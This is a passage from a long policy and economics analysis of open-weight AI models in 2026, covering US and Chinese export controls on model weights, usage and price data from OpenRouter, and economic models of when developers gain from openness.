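By then Z.ai had released GLM-5.2. It offered the model to Coding Plan subscribers on 13 June, the day after the order, and published the weights on 16 June, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, gives its size as 753 billion parameters and 1.51 terabytes. Z.ai used the MIT licence, which lets people use and share the model for almost any purpose. In describing the model, Z.ai promised "no regional limits, technical access without borders", according to SemiAnalysis.

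Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, treat Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 as a deliberate response to the order. They also say that the open release came the next day, but only subscribers got access then. When the letter reached Anthropic, it was early Saturday morning in Beijing. Z.ai could not have trained a model of this size over a weekend, so the order can have affected only when the company released the model and how it advertised it.

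Interconnects described the Saturday launch as unusual and suggested it may have been timed to benefit from bad feeling towards Anthropic. But the bad feeling it meant came from an earlier complaint, that Anthropic had quietly added safeguards affecting AI researchers. Chinese labs also tend to publish soon after training ends, so the timing may not have been a response to anything.

GLM-5.2 was only a partial substitute for Fable. Interconnects called it the first open model to work well as a general agent for programming, and compared it with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had come out 204 days earlier. It ranked above Fable on one leaderboard for design work. Anthropic's customers could also use its other models for many programming tasks. The order therefore mattered less for the work it interrupted than for showing foreign customers that the United States could cut off a closed model without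 warning.

Graylin and Rosenwasser describe how other organisations took advantage of the episode. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls, while the American defence contractor Palantir recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted to "control their fate". In the CSIS column *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, compares the episode with earlier controls on satellites and encryption. He argues that strict controls encourage buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives, but warns that controls that are too loose let dangerous technology reach adversaries. He thinks there may be no right answer.

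### Whether the law rewards publication

American law now restricts a closed model more than an equally capable open one. The Bureau of Industry and Security can order a company to stop serving a closed model to foreigners, but the export rules don't cover weights that the developer has lawfully published. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models, completed in August 2026, also leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew. A developer that wants to avoid government interference therefore has some reason to publish its weights.

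This reason is weak for a leading closed developer. Suppose it expects to sell its new model for six months before open models catch up. An order like the one in June would stop sales for 18 days, about a tenth of that time. Publishing the weights on the first day would give up all six months as the only seller. Even if the developer were certain to receive one such order for every model, it would do better to stay closed. A much longer suspension, or a permanent loss of foreign customers, could change that.

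The developers' behaviour fits this. Anthropic worked to get the order lifted and did not publish Fable's weights. Doing so would also have been a strange response to a security concern, because it could never recall them. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the administration extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI also kept its best models closed. Meta promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2 in August, two months after the order, but it gave other reasons and also had commercial ones.

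The January 2025 rule might have given a lab outside the partner countries a stronger incentive to publish its weights. If the Indian lab in the earlier example had published, it would not have needed an American agency's permission to export its own model. But BIS abandoned the rule before companies had to comply, so there is no evidence of what such a lab would have done.

Z.ai's decision was probably not a response to American law either, because it had been publishing weights for years before the order. But the order gave the company a better sales argument. A foreign business that fears losing access to a closed American model may pay more attention to one it can download, even if it rents cloud hardware to run it. American policy thus seems to encourage open releases mainly by increasing demand for them, which most benefits developers that already publish.

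The exemption for published models is also harder to justify than it was in January 2025, when BIS based it partly on the best open models being less capable than the best closed ones. A month after the order against Anthropic, Moonshot's open model K3 beat Fable 5 at web programming, although it was weaker overall and web programming is a different skill from hacking. But if an open model did match the abilities in Fable that worried the government, BIS could not recall it.

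*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares weights to encryption software, which people can copy instantly, and contrasts both with centrifuges, which inspectors can trace. It concludes that governments should concentrate on controlling hardware. They can also try to stop a company from publishing a model while it still has the only copies.

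## China's draft export catalogue of October 2026: which weights may leave the country

Chinese labs publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so China's government is better placed than any other to prevent a release. In October 2026 it proposed rules under which a lab would need a licence to publish some of its largest models. The draft would grant that licence automatically and let foreigners keep using any Chinese model through an API. The size of the change depends on whether openness was state policy or the companies' own choice, which the state willingly allowed.

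### Who chose openness

The Chinese government praised openness before there were any large language models to release. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces the official phrase "open source and openness" to the national AI plan of 2017, where it meant sharing software and research in general. Later documents added a diplomatic purpose. A 2023 initiative on AI governance promised help to developing countries, and the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 repeated the promise.

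In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), a paper for the Jamestown Foundation, compares the organization to the development bank that China launched a decade earlier, with access to models in place of loans. The paper quotes Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, who expects countries that accept the models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it".

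The state also benefits at home. Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to a model once they have its weights, and ministries, banks and the armed forces can run it on secret data without an internet connection.

These are good reasons for the Chinese government to like open weights, but there is little sign that it ordered companies to release them. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, told an interviewer that the company's flagship model was closed in 2024 and that its leaders changed their minds after seeing how famous R1 had made DeepSeek. They hoped fame would bring in paying API customers. Li also said that Americans would not accept an API from a Chinese company, so Z.ai had to release its weights to reach them.

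ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, chose to keep its Doubao models closed. Chinese media reported an argument inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to release weights in full and managers cared more about API revenue. That argument would have been pointless if a ministry had already decided the matter. State-subsidised capital isn't evidence of a government order to release weights either, because it helps closed labs too.

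Companies therefore seem to have chosen to release open weights themselves, with the approval of a state that could have overruled them. Webster infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider any of them an unacceptable risk. That is probably right, although officials may have lacked a procedure for assessing a model before its developer published it.

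### The summer talks and Xi's speech

Legal scholars were already proposing such a procedure. At a roundtable held by China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested dividing open-source AI into three tiers. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would keep technology closed if it directly affected national security, or open it only within strict limits.

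Officials began private talks with companies in June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The commerce ministry led the talks, and the state planning agency took part. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) recounts a July Reuters report that the ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on foreign access, which might cover unreleased models. Officials also suggested treating the theft or leaking of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

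ByteDance's presence suggests that the talks covered more than freely downloadable models, since it had no open-weight flagship to restrict. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) says that on 21 July the Financial Times described the talks as consultations about transferring advanced technology abroad. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* correctly predicted that any measures might appear in the next revision of China's export catalogue. It also reported that people in the industry had warned regulators against going too far.

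Concern about cyberattacks was one likely reason for the timing. Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April, could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher, told the South China Morning Post that China might decide, as the United States had, that models with such abilities were too dangerous to release, "especially in open form" (Shen, 2026).

Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, during these talks and a day after Moonshot launched K3. He called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Openness was the first of four "views" he set out, and the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". He ended by asking for better safeguards against losing control of AI. Some listeners concluded that China was committed to open weights whatever the risk,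 but Webster thinks they overlooked what Xi said about security. Xi had paired development with security in much the same way since 2014, and China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires equal emphasis on both.

Officials could use the speech to justify either policy, so the releases that followed are better evidence. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, during the talks.

### What the draft lists

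In Announcement No. 48, issued on 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions to the country's catalogue of controlled technologies (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and companies need a licence to export a restricted one. Across all three fields, the draft would place 14 of the additions in the prohibited category and 26 in the restricted one.

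The commerce ministry gave reporters one AI example from each part of the catalogue. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to write and vary malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps people find software vulnerabilities. The other AI entries cover large models, agents, AI chip design and the fast connections that join chips into a cluster.

The draft would control the export of some models because of their training data, regardless of their size. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary of 22 October from an account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explains that the ministries would prohibit exporting models trained on "core data" and restrict exporting those trained on "important data", both categories in Chinese data-security law. The ministries would also prohibit exporting agents used mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or sensitive government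 work.

A researcher told the state-run Global Times, in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), that the draft prohibits "core large models" and restricts "important" ones. If 玉渊谭天 is right that these words describe the training data, the summary is misleading, because it sounds like a ban on exporting China's best models. A lab that trains on public text and its own material would then have little to fear from the ban, however good its model became.

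The draft also sets thresholds for how powerful a model is. 玉渊谭天 mentions more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and ability ranked among the world's top ten. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the business publication Caixin (财新网), mentions only the parameter threshold.

Which models are restricted depends heavily on whether a model has to pass one of these thresholds or all of them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, well over the size limit, but uses only 104 billion for each token. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, K3 would reach 10²⁶ operations only after training on about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. K3 could therefore pass the size threshold but not the computing one, in which case it would be restricted only if passing one is enough. Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion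 parameters, or 3.5 trillion according to 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, is over the size limit either way. GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, is far below it, as are the small Qwen models that most developers build on.

China's draft uses the same figure of 10²⁶ operations that BIS chose in January 2025 for its short-lived control on closed models, but the draft also covers open models.

### Publishing a model, installing it and selling access

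The draft distinguishes using a model from receiving its weights. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A customer in Brazil who sends questions to a model through an API receives only answers, so no technology has moved.

| What a Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | No licence needed |
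| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No licence needed |
| Published the weights before the rules | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's machines | Ordinary licence |

The ministry promises that companies can export technology with an automatic licence more or less as soon as they report it. American law doesn't require even this report, because publishing a file takes it outside US export rules. The Chinese exclusion covers only what is already public, so publishing a restricted model is itself an export.

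The draft restricts sending weights privately to one customer more than publishing them for anyone to download. Suppose Moonshot trains a model with 3 trillion parameters and a bank in Singapore wants to run it on its own servers. To send the bank a copy while keeping the weights private, Moonshot would need an ordinary licence, which the ministry can refuse. If Moonshot published the weights instead, it would get an automatic licence, and the bank could download the same file.

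The ministry hasn't explained this, but it may have had practical reasons. Companies usually sell private copies of models they consider too valuable to publish, so those sales are likely to involve their best work. Installing a model for a customer can also mean sending engineers and know-how along with the file. And a published model spreads Chinese technology more widely than a sale to one bank could.

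These rules would affect companies differently. Alibaba could easily run restricted models in its data centres abroad. Moonshot and Z.ai depend on companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to reach customers they can't serve themselves, and giving a closed model to a foreign cloud company would presumably count as an ordinary export. Publication would be the easiest way for these two labs, which have the fewest chips, to get a very large model onto foreign machines, so the draft gives them another reason to publish.

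That assumes their releases would count as open source. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) describes automatic licences for "eligible" AI exports, so conditions could apply. Moonshot published K3 under its own licence and has been asking large hosts for a share of their revenue. If the ministry required weights to carry a standard licence that lets anyone resell access, Moonshot would have to choose between publishing easily and keeping that income.

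### Registration

One part of the announcement applied immediately. From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register on the commerce ministry's website before they export any listed technology. The rule also covers exports already under way on that date, as Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) points out. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They must state the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price, which is difficult for open weights because these questions have no obvious answers when anyone in the world can download the files for free.

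This evidently didn't stop DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese lab. According to 玉渊谭天, by 22 October both had registered, then released weights and licensed their technology abroad. The commentary was meant to calm fears that China was closing its door, so 玉渊谭天 had good reason to mention successes and not delays. But if its account is accurate, two leading developers got through the new procedure in under a week.

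Officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. Two lawyers who took part in those discussions, cited in the same commentary, said the ministries kept changing the technical details to keep up with the industry and adopted many of the companies' suggestions. That could explain why the draft is milder than some of the options in the summer talks. The lawyers said companies next wanted clearer instructions on how to comply.

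The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max the next day and kept its weights private. The draft is a poor explanation for that decision, because Alibaba could have expected an automatic licence to publish the weights, and it had withheld those of most earlier Max models before the draft existed.

### How the forecasts compare

Several analysts predicted China's policy before the draft appeared, most of them in August. Cheung and Wang expected "tiered governance", with basic models free to leave, frontier models subject to a security review and the most sensitive ones kept at home. The draft does have three such levels, but it is less strict about frontier models than they expected, because an automatic licence involves little review. The top tier also depends mostly on data and use, whereas some of the scholars they cite wanted to keep weights private because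 of what a model could do. One of them, Huang Li, proposed a ban on publishing any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

Webster argued a few days later that China had not yet decided how to balance openness against security. The ministries have now provisionally favoured openness, but they promise to adjust the catalogue as technology develops, so they can easily change the balance. Webster doubted that officials feared dissidents with open models, because China already monitors its internet closely. He thought the threat of cyberattacks was more likely to prompt a change. His view has held up well, since both AI technologies that the ministry chose as examples concern hacking.

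The title of a piece from the think tank CNAS, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, raises the gloomier possibility that open weights will become less available. The piece covers what this would mean for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI without depending on foreigners. The draft partly supports that fear. A company would need the state's permission to publish a very large model, and officials could make permission harder to get by changing the conditions for an automatic licence, without designing a new system. Countries that rely on Chinese weights have reason to take this seriously. But if access were closing, releases would normally become fewer or weaker, and early reports from DeepSeek and MiniMax suggest the opposite. Models that are already public would also stay outside the controls.

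Kotasthane and colleagues, also writing in August, forecast that China would gradually restrict releases from late 2028 if certain conditions were met, including that foreign developers had first come to depend on Chinese models. China drafted the legal means to restrict releases about two years before that date but has not yet used them, so the forecast is still open. The draft does weaken the reasoning about dependence, because officials were preparing controls while Chinese models were still gaining users abroad. They justified the controls mainly by the danger of misuse, which doesn't depend on how many foreigners use the models.

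### What the state seems to want

The draft's treatment of APIs is the clearest clue to the government's motives. When foreigners pay for API access, the Chinese company earns revenue while keeping the weights and control over who uses them. A government that wanted influence and revenue abroad, but worried about hackers and losing its technology, would encourage API exports and be more careful about exporting copies of the weights. The draft does both, at least for models whose weights remain private.

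The automatic licences for open releases don't fit that account, because anyone, including the hackers, can download a complete copy of the weights. If preventing cyberattacks were the government's overriding aim, it would have restricted open releases first.

One explanation, which a senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang, is that most people don't have enough computing power to run the largest Chinese models on a scale that could threaten China, and the United States, which does, already has better models. This argument is reasonable for rival states but weaker for criminals, who can rent computers and need only one successful attack. 玉渊谭天 argues that testing a model for dangers costs far less than training it, so publishing the weights lets many more people look for problems.

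Diplomacy also plays some part in the rules. Xinhua reported that members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization would get additional help with technology exports. This special treatment is a mild form of sorting countries into friends and rivals, which 玉渊谭天 criticises the United States for doing while presenting the Chinese rules as neutral.

By the engineer's reasoning, the policy might change if a Chinese lab took the lead. While American labs are ahead, China loses little by publishing weights, because the strongest rival can already do everything the published models can. The weights of a leading Chinese model would give American labs something they lacked, and would be more useful to an attacker than anything else available. The top-ten threshold would already make such a model a restricted export, so the ministry would only have to decide that it no longer qualified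 for an automatic licence.

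## What open releases have done to prices, market shares and closed developers

China's draft catalogue matters to other countries only if people there use Chinese models. Nobody knows exactly how many do. The best public figures come from companies that pass requests on to many different models, and they suggest that open models in general have gained users much faster than revenue.

### Shares of use and shares of revenue

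*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that had passed through OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models and publishes figures on how much customers use each one. Chinese open models handled as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Over the year to November 2025 they averaged 13%, slightly less than the 13.7% for open models from other countries. Closed models from outside China averaged 70%. Use of open models jumped after major releases such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 and then stayed higher, so people were probably not just trying them out.

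*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from the same website and found that the share of all open models rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. It attributes the fall to popular closed models from xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model. Aubakirova and colleagues, who also studied this website, put the share in late 2025 higher, at about a third.

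Open models then took the lead on OpenRouter. In June 2026 the investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that they accounted for 69.1% of tokens from models he could classify as open or closed.

Closed models have a larger share of revenue than of usage because they cost more. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models had on average 80% of OpenRouter's tokens but more than 95% of the revenue, at about six times the price of open models. These figures are consistent, since 80% of tokens at six times the price would bring in 96% of revenue.

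There seems to be no newer published split of revenue. If closed models still cost six times as much as open ones in June 2026, their 30.9% of tokens would have brought in about 73% of the revenue. Open models' share of revenue would have risen from under 5% to more than a quarter.

### Why OpenRouter is not the market

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for AI inference. Demirer and colleagues mention that Microsoft's Azure service processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, about as many as OpenRouter served in the whole year.

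OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Many are young companies that build apps, and programming made up nearly half of customers' recent use in Demirer and colleagues' data. They chose a service whose main attraction is easy switching between models. A bank with a contract for Claude or GPT would normally buy from the developer or a large cloud company, so its use would not appear in OpenRouter's data. The data therefore probably overstate how willing businesses are to switch to open models.

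OpenRouter's figures also leave out open models that people run on their own machines, which biases the figures against open models. They exclude subscriptions to apps such as ChatGPT too, which bring closed developers a lot of their revenue. Because there are errors in both directions, it is safer to use the figures to see which way developers are moving than to estimate anybody's share of the whole market.

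*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese models had 72.7% of the tokens among the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter in January 2026. This figure excludes closed models and less-used open models.

Hugging Face's download counts are a poor measure of how much models are used. According to theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, Hugging Face's summer 2026 report counted 2.96 million public models, and about 1.5% of them, or some 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters accounted for 83% of all-time downloads, and that no model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. Many of these small models sort documents or help search engines find them, rather than write text.

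The leading open developer also differs between the two sites. Qwen leads easily in downloads, but on OpenRouter people used 14.4 trillion tokens of DeepSeek's models in the year to November 2025 and 5.6 trillion of Qwen's. Both rankings can be right, because small Qwen models run on a laptop while DeepSeek's large ones usually need a host. Hugging Face (2026) says Qwen also leads among models people run locally, followed by Google's Gemma.

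### The price gap

Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models and found that open ones cost 87% less per input token than closed ones with the same score on a combined index of tests. Competition among hosts is an obvious reason. The number of companies offering inference on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mostly to serve open models. At least ten companies offered each of the 14 most widely hosted open models, while most closed models had one seller.

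Nagle and Yue calculated what users would save if they stopped paying for a closed model whenever an open one was both cheaper and better on tests. They estimated that average prices would fall by more than 70% and that the whole market would save $24.8 billion in 2025. But tests leave out much of what a business pays for, including reliability, support and confidence about where its data goes. A company may also have spent months fitting its software to one model. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and describe the $24.8 billion as the value customers implicitly place on everything the study could not measure, rather than money they could gain simply by switching.

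Some closed models are also cheap. In data from Aubakirova and colleagues, users paid about 15 cents per million tokens for Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash and 39 cents for a version of the open DeepSeek V3, and they used Google's model about a third more. A developer with its own chips and a large cloud business can charge very little without releasing its model's weights.

Open models can also be expensive. Moonshot and Z.ai raised their prices in 2026 while they were short of chips. Output from Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost more than three times as much as output from Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max. Publishing weights pushes the price down only when enough other companies can run the model, and few could run one as large as K3.

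### Why prices fell

Prices for a given level of performance have fallen very quickly, and open models account for only part of the decline. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes. They calculated the cost of running each model on a set of test questions, using the cheapest host available, and estimated how fast that cost fell between April 2024 and November 2025 for models with the same score.

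Gundlach and colleagues reasoned that competition among hosts leaves little margin in the price of open models, so a fall in that price should come from better technology. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, and they attributed the rest of the fall in open models' prices to better algorithms. If prices across all models fell faster than those of open models, the difference should come from closed developers accepting thinner margins.

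The table shows the results of this method for the best-value models on two tests. Each number is the factor by which the price of the same performance fell in a year, and the first row is the product of the last three.

| | Graduate-level science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in price | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
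| Thinner margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |

On a logarithmic scale, where factors that multiply can be added, thinner margins account for about 9% of the fall in price for science questions and about 37% for mathematics. Algorithms account for about 70% for science questions and about 48% for mathematics.

These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the total fall in mathematics prices is 5 to 26, and for open models alone it is 2 to 11. The intervals overlap, so margins may hardly have changed. The method also cannot show whose competition reduced margins, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were competing hard with one another and would have cut prices to some extent even if nobody had published any weights.

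Some of the progress in algorithms is itself due to openness. Gundlach and colleagues count distillation as algorithmic progress, along with designs that use only part of a model for each token. DeepSeek published detailed accounts of such designs, which any lab, open or closed, could copy. Open releases may therefore have lowered prices more by spreading methods than by competing for customers, but nobody has measured that effect.

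*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives open competition a larger role. Du searched for the date when the price trend changed and found May 2024, when DeepSeek released V2 at 14 cents per million input tokens. But OpenAI released GPT-4o the same month at $5, a sixth of GPT-4's original price, and the data can't separate the effects of the two releases. The test also used only 60 prices, 16 of them from before the break. Du picked the date that fitted best and then tested it as if it had been chosen in advance, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

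Closed developers have rarely responded to an open release by cutting the price of a model already on sale. Gundlach and colleagues found one such change in their data. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open models. Closed developers usually release a better model at about the same price. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, cost nearly the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

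Customers have mostly used the gains to get better models rather than lower bills. The average price they paid on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million input tokens throughout 2025. The cost of running the best model through a set of tests rose 3- to 18-fold per year, because the best models are larger and write far more before they answer.

### Whether models have become a commodity

In 2023 a Google employee wrote an internal memo titled "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI", which soon leaked. The employee warned that developers of open models were copying the abilities of closed ones so quickly that nobody would be able to charge much for a model.

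Hosting a single open model comes closest to being a commodity, since every host starts with the same file. But Demirer and colleagues found that 14% of hosts were at least five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model, and that some charged much more than others. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured hosts in late 2025 and found that list prices were fairly close together, while speed, maximum text length and error handling varied a lot. A business that moves to the cheapest host may get noticeably worse service.

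Different models are even less interchangeable. Aubakirova and colleagues compared price and use across models and found that a model costing 10% less was used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. They concluded that models are not yet a commodity. But their comparison mixes good and bad models, and an expensive model may be popular because it is better. Demirer and colleagues compared the same model at different hosts from day to day and found that a 10% price cut increased use by slightly more than 10%, so customers evidently care about price when they know they are getting the same model.

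Closed developers kept growing after the release of R1, a free model as good as o1, which is hard to reconcile with the memo. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that businesses' yearly spending on model APIs rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025, the months after that release. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic, which depends much more on its API, said its annualised revenue had reached $14 billion by February 2026, up from about $1 billion at the start of 2025.

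Revenue does not measure profit, and a commodity business can also grow quickly when demand grows. But customers who thought models were interchangeable would have had no reason to pay Anthropic several times the price of an open model.

Last year's level of performance has become a commodity. The lowest price of a model as good as the original GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues. A closed developer can charge a high price for a new model until others match it, and then needs a better one. The memo's author was right that abilities would spread quickly, but underestimated how much customers would pay to have them a few months early.

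Investors have struggled to judge how open releases affect profits. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, because investors feared that cheap models would need fewer chips. Its quarterly sales have since grown greatly. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares that episode with the launch of Kimi K3 and finds that overall share prices fell by similar amounts, but different companies lost value. The paper examines the idea that open models move profits between parts of the AI industry without reducing the total. Nvidia's results fit that idea, as does Amazon's decision to release Ergo and earn money from running it. However, a fall in share prices over a few days is weak evidence because it reflects only what investors expected.

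### gpt-oss, Gemma and Mistral Large 4

OpenAI answered the open models by releasing some of its own. In January 2025, days after R1 came out, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, but added that not everyone there agreed and that it was not the highest priority. That August the company published two models called gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It said they would complement its paid models, help organisations that could not afford or use the paid ones, and encourage people to build on American technology.

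OpenAI gave up little by releasing gpt-oss. It said the larger model was about as good as o4-mini, one of its cheaper closed models, and two days later it launched GPT-5, a closed model better than both. Customers who needed to keep data on their own machines could not use GPT-5, so for those customers gpt-oss mostly competed with Qwen and Llama.

People quickly began using OpenAI's open models. By the end of November 2025 they had used 1.65 trillion tokens through these models on OpenRouter. The monthly average was nearly twice that of Mistral's open models over the year. Lambert and Brand calculate that the larger gpt-oss model was downloaded 17 to 20 times as often as their benchmark for models of its size. There is no sign that the release hurt OpenAI's paid business, which kept growing.

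Google has done much the same since February 2024, when it released the first Gemma models. It described them as a contribution to developers and researchers, built from the same research as its paid Gemini models. It also offered new users free credits for its cloud, which suggests a further motive like Amazon's. But Gemma's small models are designed to run on a phone or laptop, where Google earns no cloud revenue, though they do keep developers familiar with its tools.

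*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) explains why a company might publish its weaker models and sell its stronger ones. In the paper's analysis, a developer that publishes a model gives up revenue from access but gains reputation, while users pay to run the model themselves. The better the model is initially, the more revenue it could earn without outsiders' help, so the developer prefers to keep it closed. The paper gives Google as an example, and gpt-oss fits the pattern equally well.

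Mistral, by contrast, does not have a much stronger closed business to protect. Its first models made it the leading open developer, and European models were the base for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024, according to Lambert and Brand. That share had fallen to 4% by February 2026. In October 2026 Mistral published the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Mistral presented the model as a way for Europe to remain independent of foreign suppliers.

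That is a sensible thing to sell after the American order against Anthropic in June 2026, and open weights make the promise more credible. But a French ministry could also download a Chinese or American model and run it in Paris. As a European company, Mistral can also install the model, support it and develop the next one, and it can charge for all of that.

### When a seller gains from openness

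OpenAI, Google and Mistral sell access to models and also publish some. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) works out how open such a seller should be when it expects a competitor.

Their model has two periods and three companies. In the first period, an established developer offers the only AI model, and an application company pays it a fee, *w*, for each unit of use. The application company also spends money adapting the model. The better it adapts the model, the more people use the application, so *Q* stands for both quality and use. Reaching quality *Q* costs *cQ*² / (1 + *η*), where *c* is a constant and *η* is the developer's openness, so more openness makes adaptation cheaper.

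In the second period a competitor arrives with a low fee, and the application company chooses again. Its experience with the first model makes that model cheaper to adapt further, by a factor of 1 + *kQ*₁, where *Q*₁ is first-period use and *k* measures how much the company learns from it. But the tools and information that the established developer published also help to adapt the competitor's model, by a factor of 1 + *η*₁. Both developers charge the low fee by then and are fully open, so everything else cancels out. The application company stays if

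*kQ*₁ ≥ *η*₁

In other words, it stays if its experience is worth at least as much as the help that openness gave the competitor.

The developer then has three strategies worth considering, and the most profitable one depends on *k*. The table uses the paper's formulas and example values, with a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5.

| | Weak learning (*k* = 0.10) | Stronger (*k* = 0.21) | Strongest (*k* = 0.26) |
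|---|---|---|---|
| First-period fee | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| First-period openness | 1.5 | 0.36 | 1.41 |
| First-period use | 3.1 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Who supplies the second period | Competitor | Established developer | Established developer |
| Developer's total fees | 7.8 | 8.1 | 9.5 |

When learning is weak, the developer can't keep its customer at a reasonable cost. It publishes everything to increase use before the customer leaves, and it charges the high fee. Xu and colleagues call this strategy Harvest.

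When learning is stronger, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile. Under the Defend strategy, the developer still charges the high fee but cuts openness sharply to make switching harder, and accepts less use in the meantime. When learning is stronger still, the developer does better with the Dominate strategy. It cuts its fee so that the customer uses the model heavily and learns a lot about it. That experience makes the customer so unlikely to leave that the developer can reopen most of what it had closed.

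If a government requires full openness, nothing changes where learning is weak, because the developer was already fully open. In the middle case, the requirement helps everyone except the established developer, because adaptation gets cheaper and the fee stays the same.

In the last case it can backfire. At full openness the customer would leave even if the developer kept its fee low, because use would be 5.6, and 5.6 times 0.26 is 1.46, just short of the 1.5 needed. With no future business to win, the developer raises its fee to 2.5, and first-period use falls from 5.4 to 3.1. Second-period use rises from 13.6 to 14.1 because the competitor's model is now easier to adapt. Total welfare, which is all the companies' profits plus the benefit to users, falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

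With these numbers, the trap occurs only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top 4% of the range that the model covers. At 0.25 the developer would also have chosen the low fee, yet the same requirement would raise welfare by 6%. According to the paper, the trap can also disappear if part of the customer's experience carries over to the competitor's model. The model is therefore a reason to consider, before requiring openness, how developers might change their prices, but it is weak evidence that such a rule would do harm.

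### Which companies the model fits

The most important assumption is that the developer collects a fee for its AI model however open it is, although users of open weights can normally avoid paying one. The economic model also leaves out development costs and assumes that all AI models are equally capable and that the application company considers only its profit in the current period.

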